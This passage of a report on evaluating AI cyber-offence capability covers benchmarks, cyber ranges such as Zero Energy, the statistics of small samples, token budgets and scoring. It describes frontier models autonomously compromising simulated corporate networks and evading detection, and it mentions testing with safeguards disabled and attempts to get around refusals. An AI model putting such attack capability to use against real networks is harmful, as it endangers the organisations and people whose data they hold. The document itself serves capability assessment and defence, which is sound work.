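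The difference between the top two is within the margin of error, but the lead over GPT-5.4 is much more certain. All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times, Mythos Preview 72 times and GPT-5.4 55 times. Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four percentage points between the two reports, perhaps because AISI ran new attempts or changed the tasks.

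Comparing scores across difficulty levels can also mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved about 85% of apprentice tasks but about 93% of the harder practitioner tasks. The model had a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each apprentice task and 50 million for each practitioner task, which may well explain the higher score on the harder tasks.

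Models can solve the tasks that take people longest and still fail shorter ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Six tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Most of its failures at the expert level must therefore have been on shorter tasks.

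### Known flaws in real software

Real programs are much larger than most puzzles and were not designed to be solved. CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws that people had already found in 188 software projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. The evaluator runs the input on the flawed version and a repaired one, and counts a success only if it crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

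When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security vendor depthfirst.

Still, an attacker usually wants to steal data or control a machine, and a crash achieves neither. CVE-Bench tests for outcomes closer to these goals. It has 40 web applications with known flaws, and an attack succeeds if it causes any of eight harmful outcomes, such as reading protected files. OpenAI uses 34 of the applications and withholds both the description of the flaw and the source code, so its models also have to find the flaw. The CVE-Bench paper reported that the best agents could exploit up to 13% of the tasks, but those agents are now out of date.

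*BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses flaws for which companies had paid outsiders a reward, or "bounty". It includes 40 such flaws across 25 systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485, and has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and repairing them. A bounty roughly indicates how serious the flaw was to the company that paid, but it also depends on how generous the company is, so the total for the flaws a model exploits doesn't measure the damage the model could do.

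Most of these tests end in a pass or a fail. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, instead check for 16 separate capabilities, so that they can see where a model gets stuck. They chose 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a description of the flaw and the code that repaired it. The capabilities form five groups, from easiest to hardest:

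1. reaching the faulty code;
2. triggering the flaw, so that the faulty and repaired versions behave differently;
3. gaining some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage;
4. reading or changing memory outside the sandbox;
5. taking over the program and running the attacker's own code in it.

A program checks every capability. For example, it tests whether a model can read memory by hiding a random number there and requiring the model to return it. A model can't pass by claiming success or by repeating an answer from an earlier round.

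In May 2026, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but they rarely got much further. GPT-5.5 was the only public model that exploited a flaw to run its own code. It did so on one of the 41 flaws, and only when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's command-line software as the scaffold. Mythos Preview, which they tested under an agreement with Anthropic, did so on 18. On CyberGym, where a crash counts as success, the gap between the public models and Mythos Preview would have looked much smaller.

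A scale of this kind also measures partial skill in weaker models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same test. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, so it would have scored zero if the test had counted only complete takeovers. The most capable models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

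### Flaws that nobody planted

Epoch AI stresses that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker who doesn't already know of a flaw needs both. In most of the tests above, the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym to cover the whole path from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

Evaluators can also measure discovery by counting the new flaws that people find with a model's help. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked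 program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that runs such a search under fixed conditions. Each challenge consists of a real system, a security goal, and a starting position with a set budget and tools. For example, the model may start with the access of an ordinary phone app and have to read a file that the app isn't allowed to read. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route, but it hides a flag that appears only when the model reaches the goal, so success is as easy to check as in a CTF.

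Irregular also places markers to detect partial progress. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way around the browser's limits, even if it fails to reach the goal.

Nobody knows in advance how hard these challenges are. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how thoroughly other people have already searched the software for flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company, working with OpenAI, compares two OpenAI models from 2026:

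| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The increase from 34 to 86 is too large to be luck, but the difficulty levels are much less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. If the difficulty predictions were good, scores would fall from each level to the next. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong and says it adjusts them after the tests. For now, the total score is a better guide than the level a model has supposedly reached.

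The zero for Elite challenges also comes from a fairly small group. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals mean there were at most about 30 Elite challenges.

Some of the 86 solved challenges use older software with a known flaw and test only whether the model can exploit it, so the total doesn't show how many new flaws the model found. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but Irregular doesn't report how many of the 86 solutions relied on one. In one browser challenge, the testers had switched off a sandbox that ordinary users have, so the attack would have needed a second flaw to take over a normal browser.

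### Saturation, leaked solutions and faulty tasks

Many single-skill tests, like Google DeepMind's 50 challenges, are now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company's existing tests, including those rated hard, as mostly saturated for some recent models. Saturation can hide real differences between models. Epoch AI argues that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because they compared the two on tests that both had nearly completed.

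Saturated tests are still useful for measuring weaker models. If an open-weight model reaches the top score on a test that only closed models could complete a year earlier, anyone can now download a model with that skill.

The highest achievable score can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The problem is larger in ExploitGym, where the model has to exploit each of 898 real flaws to run its own code. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws make this possible, even with standard defences switched off. At 65%, about 584 tasks would be solvable, so a model that solved 400 would have a raw score of about 45% but would have solved about 69% of the solvable tasks.

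Strict checking can also count real successes as failures. In CyberGym, a model that crashes the program through a different flaw may get no credit, although this is arguably harder. Epoch AI considers the instructions unclear on this point. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, uses a grading method that accepts valid solutions that simpler graders reject. Its test runs also found three new flaws and earned a $20,000 reward from Google.

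Leaked solutions can inflate scores. Solutions to public challenges circulate online, and fixes for known flaws are often public too, so a model may have seen either in its training data. Irregular calls this "known-solution contamination" and points out that a success may then reflect recall as well as reasoning. Private challenges reduce the risk, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

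Unplanted flaws can test discovery only until the software maker publishes a fix. After that, the test measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Irregular therefore saves dated versions of its challenge set, called snapshots, and considers two results comparable only if the tests used the same snapshot at the same time. It used the same snapshot for both OpenAI models, but its article doesn't give the dates of the runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol was tested earlier, part of GPT-6 Astra's lead could come from information published in between.

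### Staying hidden and keeping access

Intruders often need to avoid detection and keep their access for weeks. Single-skill tests rarely measure these abilities, partly because a CTF challenge ends when the model submits the flag. The evaluator sees that the model got in, but not whether it would have set off an alarm or could have returned after a restart.

AISI acknowledges that its narrow tasks cover only some of the skills that matter in real attacks. The skills it names as examples are mostly about finding and exploiting weaknesses. Irregular does test evasion, in a separate suite of 22 short challenges:

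| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at two of the 22 challenges. Both must have tested evasion, because the model succeeded on every attempt in the other two categories. The suite is small, but the result suggests that a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying unnoticed, a difference that an average over all three skills would hide.

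Some of the FrontierCyber phone challenges require the model to keep its access after a restart. Irregular says future challenges could require a model to reach its goal without setting off certain alerts.

### What a solved challenge says about the user

To assess uplift, Liu and colleagues had AI agents attempt the *Cybench* challenges alone. Their experiments therefore don't support their reason for choosing CTFs, which is that these allow "precise measurement of the practical capability gains that AI provides to a user". Elsewhere in their report, they call the challenges a "proxy", which is a better description.

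The same solo score can go with very different gains. Take an invented agent that solves 70 of 100 challenges by itself:

| User | Solves alone | Solves with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced security tester | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Novice who can run the agent | 3 | 68 | 65 |
| Novice who only copies advice from the chatbot version | 3 | 15 | 12 |

The score of 70 measures how much help is available, but not whether the user can get that help or needs it. The human solving times in *Cybench* can't show this either, because they come from the fastest competitors and not from the people a model might newly enable to carry out attacks.

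With only 40 challenges, even the agent's own score isn't very precise. If the challenges were a random sample of all similar ones, the score of a model that solved half of them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

A user may also have another model that is just as good. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of its narrow suite. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Even if Opus 4.6 scores highly on its own, access to it would add little on tasks like these for someone who can already run GLM-5.2.

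Liu and colleagues tested models available by the end of January 2026 and found that the agents tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they failed to correct their own errors. A user who understood an error message could have helped some of those attempts succeed.

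## Simulated networks that test a whole attack

Evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can get through a whole attack. An agent that can't correct its own errors may still solve a short puzzle on the first try, but an attack on a company network can take dozens of steps, and one early mistake can ruin the later ones.

### Why skill at each step is not enough

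Suppose the thief who wants a hotel group's guest records has an AI agent running on the bookings manager's computer. The agent finds a saved password, a shared folder with 4,000 files and connections to six other machines. A CTF description would usually specify which of these to work on, but in a simulated network the agent has to find the next step itself.

The agent has to take the steps of an attack in an order that works. A password may open a server that the agent discovers only nine hours later, so it has to keep track of everything it has found. When an attempt fails, it must work out whether its idea was wrong or it only mistyped a command. If it misjudges this, it abandons the right route or wastes hours on a dead end.

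Even an agent with all the necessary skills can fail, because small chances of failure add up. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the agent has the same chance of success at each one, independently of the others:

| Chance of success at each step | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right and can recover from one failure at each step does as well as an agent that gets 99% right and can't recover. The last column is a best case, because an agent that fails for lack of knowledge will probably fail the second time too.

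The same arithmetic explains why scores on whole attacks can jump. An increase in the success rate per step from 90% to 99% looks modest on a single-skill test, but it raises the chance of completing the whole attack from 3% to 72% if the model can't retry failed steps.

### How evaluators build and score a range

The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that AISI wanted more than CTFs because they are unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing the monitoring that a real intruder would face. AISI planned to build ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

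This is specialist work, and AISI had help from SpecterOps, an American security company. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ready-made and custom ranges, and the option to run many copies of a range at once. Each attempt should start on a fresh copy because an attack changes the network. If one agent crashes a server or changes a password, the next agent faces a different test.

Designers often include a planted path, a route to the goal made of weaknesses that they chose and tested themselves. This guarantees that the range is solvable and gives evaluators a list of steps they can use to score partial progress. With this kind of scoring, a model that gets stuck at step 20 of 32 still gets credit for the first 19. Google DeepMind, by contrast, counted only complete attacks when it reported the score of zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

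Counting steps is a rough measure, though. One step may take a person five minutes and the next half a day. A model that gets stuck at step 20 receives no credit for later steps it could have managed, and if a model finds a shortcut past ten steps, the evaluators must decide whether those ten count. A planted path also limits what the test can prove, since it contains only weaknesses the designers already knew about.

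### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges have planted paths. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Its path has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment in a plant. Its path has seven steps. On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

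*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The first complete attack came in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish it, with 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and a slightly different figure for GPT-5.5:

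| Model | The Last Ones | 95% interval for The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |

The intervals are calculated from the number of attempts and do not come from AISI. They are wide because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI repeated the test thousands of times. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from 7% to 65%, and any true rate in that range is reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would be very unlikely, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be.

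AISI's May report does not explain why GPT-5.5's count went from 2 to 3. The institute may have run new attempts or counted an old one differently. The difference has no bearing on how good the model is, because a model with an unchanged success rate will often complete one more or one fewer attack in ten. Anyone quoting either figure should still say which report it comes from.

The change in Mythos Preview's score has a clearer explanation. AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. A model's name may therefore not be enough to identify which version was tested, and AISI points out that capability can jump without a new release. But the rise from 3 to 6 completed attacks on The Last Ones is weak evidence of such a jump. If the two checkpoints were equally good and completed nine attacks between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at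 least three about 37% of the time.

The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had completed that range before. One fair success shows that a model can complete a range at least occasionally, but three successes in ten attempts leave its reliability very uncertain.

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt over ten attempts at The Last Ones. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each. On average, the failed attempts therefore got past the halfway point, but this doesn't show whether they all stopped at the same obstacle.

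The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, since models completed the 32-step range before the seven-step Cooling Tower. In April, according to AISI, Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary computer systems, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

### Zero Energy, a range with no planted path

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, again with help from SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government body that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, stresses that the institute planted no route to the goal. The NCSC's reviewers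 found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up in detail. The company has separate systems of accounts and permissions for its offices, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and automated software protects individual machines.

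The model starts on a computer that can reach the network, but it has no username or password. It has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. The scrambled password is easy to check, like the flag in a CTF. AISI gave the models this goal and no further directions.

The two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run:

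| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Leaving the run out is reasonable, since the model had no chance to finish.

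The costs are low compared with an expert's pay. At the $500,000 annual salary Google DeepMind assumed for its survey, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of work. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Reports that the model needed only five hours refer to this run, and the median run took almost three times as long.

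AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, did. AISI knew this network better than anyone and had years of test results, yet it still misjudged how long the range would go uncompleted, so difficulty ratings in general should be treated with caution.

Testers also can't know in advance whether a range without a planted path is solvable. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's failure could have meant either that it was too weak or that the network had no way in. The later successes proved that a route existed and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it.

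According to Help Net Security, the two Astra models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of better independent problem-solving. That is plausible, but part of the change may come from the different test. A planted path made of known weaknesses requires much less original research, so an earlier model might have had no reason to try it.

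The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also depends on the test. Irregular compared the two models on three suites, including CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra improved most on FrontierCyber, so its gain on CyScenarioBench must have been smaller than the rise from 15% to 38% on the search for unplanted flaws. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Only complete attacks count there, so a moderate improvement at each step could produce a jump of that size.

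### How far twelve successes in one network go

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate. A model with a 74% rate would succeed 12 times in a row less than 3% of the time, so a lower rate is hard to believe. But a model with a 90% rate would do so about 28% of the time, so the perfect score doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, even on this range.

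The results show that it is far more reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that it is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, whose interval for 11 out of 11 is about 72% to 100%. The measured difference between the two Astra models is in speed and cost.

All these intervals apply to new runs on the same network. For estimating what share of well-protected company networks the model could take over, Zero Energy counts as one observation, however many times AISI repeats the test. The same calculation for 1 success in 1 network gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval assumes the network was chosen at random from all such networks, but AISI designed it. All twelve runs could have relied on a weakness that hardly any other company has.

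Evaluators would learn more about how a model performs on other networks by running it once on each of twelve different networks than by running it twelve times on one. But each new network of this quality could take another five months to build, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 if the median is typical. With less work, evaluators could make variants of one range with different software, permissions and mistakes, although networks from the same designers would probably still resemble each other.

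### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

The conditions of the test pushed the result in both directions. The first column below follows Help Net Security's account, and the second is a judgement about the likely effect:

| Condition in the test | Likely effect for the model |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled | Easier than with the public version |
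| No people or AI systems responded to alarms | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it worked badly on the simulated machines | Easier |
| The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier than on an up-to-date network |
| A misconfigured router gave the models extra access | Easier |
| The network had no real users and no neglected old systems | Probably harder, with nobody to deceive and fewer old weaknesses |
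| No human guided the model | Harder than for a skilled attacker using it |
| The company used no cloud services | Unclear |

Safeguards affect what the public can do with these models. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran those tests itself, and they don't show how far a persistent attacker would get over many hours.

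The misconfigured router is the most serious of these problems. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and use them to reach the protected ones. Because of the error, the models could contact protected internal servers from their starting computer, though they still had no passwords. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, but not of whether they can get in from the internet.

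Because of the accidental weakness, AISI didn't test the network it had designed. The weakness could still be realistic, since administrators of real networks also misconfigure routers, and this mistake got past the reviewers. The next version will have stronger isolation between its parts and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeds from inside but fails from outside, the difference will show how much the difficulty of first breaking in protects a company.

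Some press accounts have made the Zero Energy range sound easier than it was. Mathur describes it as a small, weakly defended company network with stronger security controls, which is contradictory. AISI called The Last Ones "weakly defended". Zero Energy was small and had nobody responding to alarms, but its technical protections were much stronger than those of The Last Ones.

AISI says the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is fair as a comment on how much AISI did to get the best from the models, since a better scaffold, a larger token budget or help from a skilled person could all improve their performance. However, the success rate isn't a minimum for hardened networks in general. The same models might succeed less often if the router were fixed, the missing protections switched on and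 the software updated.

### Adding defenders who respond

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody investigated warnings, disconnected suspicious computers or changed stolen passwords. Active defenders do these things during an attack, so whether the attack succeeds can depend on how long it takes.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra look equally reliable on the undefended range, but their median attack times are 15.4 and 42.6 hours. Suppose that defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. A 15.4-hour attack would finish before they stopped it about 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time, so the faster model would succeed about four times as often.

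Real defenders don't have a fixed chance per hour of detecting an attacker. They are more likely to notice an agent that tries 10,000 passwords than one that waits and uses a stolen one. An agent may be able to avoid detection by working more slowly, but it has no reason to on an undefended range. If its activity there is noisy, evaluators can't tell whether it could have stayed quiet. GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's evasion challenges suggest that staying hidden remains one of its weaker skills.

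One way to test both sides is an attack-and-defence competition, in which each team protects its own machines while trying to break into the others'. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI security tools, has run related experiments with automated attackers and defenders. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when a defender closed network connections and changed security rules during the attack, attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the configuration. Without active resistance, attackers could take over the environments completely.

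These results come from Alias Robotics, a vendor that promotes this type of product. Its press release, *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), highlights the best result, a drop in attacker success "from 100% to 0%", without mentioning that attackers still succeeded 55% of the time in some configurations. That success rate is still a serious threat. The experiments do support the narrower claim that a success rate measured on an undefended network can fall substantially when the network is actively defended.

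Tests with AI defenders should also measure whether the defended network's services keep working, not just how often the attacker succeeds. A hotel group could stop every intruder by disconnecting all its computers, but then it couldn't take bookings. Organisers of competitions between human teams usually deduct points when a team's services stop working, and these tests need a similar rule.

AISI announced in May that it would add active defences to its tests to make them more realistic. RAND has a similar reason to want them, since the challenges that Claude Code solved so cheaply also had no defenders. Both organisations would have to decide how good the defenders should be. Human teams are expensive, and their performance varies from day to day. Automated defenders are more consistent, but a model that learns one trick to fool them may get a perfect score that is little evidence of how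 it would do against people.

The score would also need more detail than success or failure, because an intruder caught after copying a hotel group's guest records is almost as bad for the group as one who is never caught. Evaluators could record how long the agent went unnoticed, what it had reached by then, and whether it regained access after the defenders removed it.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

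The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside AISI's results. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, wrote it and doesn't treat Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him on both points.

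Haigh nevertheless considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks by themselves. This is compatible with Haigh's position on well-protected organisations in general, because it requires only that some organisations are poorly protected. Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and the NCSC has seen poor security in its own work.

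The inference from Zero Energy to weaker networks still has a gap, because a network can be weak in some ways and strong in others. A company with old software and careless passwords may pay an outside firm to watch for intruders day and night. Its network may also be hard to enter from the internet, a stage that the misconfigured router let the models skip. However, "some share" is a modest claim that would be true even if the models could take over only one company in a hundred. AISI's test provides no way to estimate the actual percentage.

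According to AISI, a real attacker would also have to deal with the model's safeguards, get into the network and avoid or outpace a security team. A human attacker could supply some of what the model lacks, for example by buying a stolen password and letting the model take over from there. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help such a person, so its results show autonomous capability but not uplift.

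Haigh advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and watch continuously for intruders. He also recommends treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He admits the protective measures are familiar and says only the urgency is new. According to Diario TI, he expects attacks like these to be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time.

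The first barrier to disappear may be the developer's control over who can use the model. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and he expects them to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May 2027. People who run such a model on their own computers could remove its refusals, and no company would monitor what they asked it to do.

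## How test conditions and scoring change the result

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy depended partly on how many tokens AISI let it use. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, which is more than most tests allow, at most 6 of the 12 runs (50%) would have reached the goal, unless the model had found a way to use fewer.

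A model's score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance by giving it a good scaffold, suitable tools, clear instructions, and enough tokens, time and attempts. A capable model can look harmless if elicitation is weak.

### Scaffolds, time limits and hints

The scaffold can affect how soon an agent gives up. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals and AI agents looked for flaws in the same live systems. The professionals kept reporting flaws throughout their allotted time, but most agents declared themselves finished early. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while a third agent, ARTEMIS, kept working. An agent that stops after 20 minutes may miss flaws that the same model would have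 found in a day. To counter early stopping, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a scaffold to invite the model to refine each answer it submitted or try a substantially different approach.

Time limits can have the same effect as giving up early. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents had 15 minutes to attack some machines and defend others. The intervals published for their success rates are consistent with 13 break-ins, 6 captures of an ordinary user's flag and 1 capture of the administrator's flag in a sample of 46. One agent found ways to gain higher privileges but ran out of time before capturing any flag. Few real attackers have to finish in 15 minutes, so the figure of 1 in 46 probably understates what those agents could have done with more time.

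Other conditions make a test easier than a real attack. On one Google DeepMind challenge, a Gemini model succeeded ten times as often when it could see how the monitoring program worked. Describing the flaw, providing source code or switching off protections can also help a model. A reader needs to know about both this help and the limits, because the help raises the score and the limits lower it.

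### Token budgets

Evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small when models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, because extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this began to change with the models of November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

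The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds between 5 and 6 points. A developer who saw only the 5% figure might decide that the model needed no extra protection.

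A token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

Small budgets can also hide improvements in newer models. McFadyen and colleagues examined up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including two of AISI's cyber tests. Newer generations usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish success rates across a range of budgets and compare models at the same budget.

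These findings show why a result is usually a lower bound on a model's ability at the tested tasks. A model that completes a task fairly can do it, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. Its ability may be well above the result if its success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, as Mythos Preview's was when AISI stopped it at 100 million tokens on the early ranges. Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

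An attacker with limited money wouldn't necessarily choose the largest budget. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The following figures are invented:

| Token budget per run | Average cost of a run | Successes in 100 runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 1 | $100 |
| 10 million | $4 | 20 | $20 |
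| 50 million | $12 | 30 | $40 |

With the smallest budget, an attacker pays for many runs that stop too soon, and with the largest, for many that continue long after a mistake that keeps them from succeeding. A fraud gang would choose the middle budget, while a state that badly wanted to get into one particular system might pay for the largest. In practice, the price would deter neither, because AISI spent an average of about $10 per run at its 50-million-token limit, and no run cost as much as $60.

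### One attempt or many

"Pass@1" is the chance that a model succeeds in a single attempt, and "pass@k" is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In an update on his research into cyberattack tasks, Peters (2025) cites a pass@1 of about 82% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on part of *Cybench*. Google DeepMind counts the challenges a model solves at least once, which is a form of pass@k.

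If a model has a chance p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts and an 89% chance in 10.

Evaluators can't calculate pass@k from an average over different tasks. Suppose two models each average 20% pass@1 on ten tasks. The first has a 20% chance of solving each task, so in 10 attempts per task it would solve about nine of them at least once. The second always solves the same two tasks and never the other eight, so it would still solve only two. A person who could retry would get far more from the first model.

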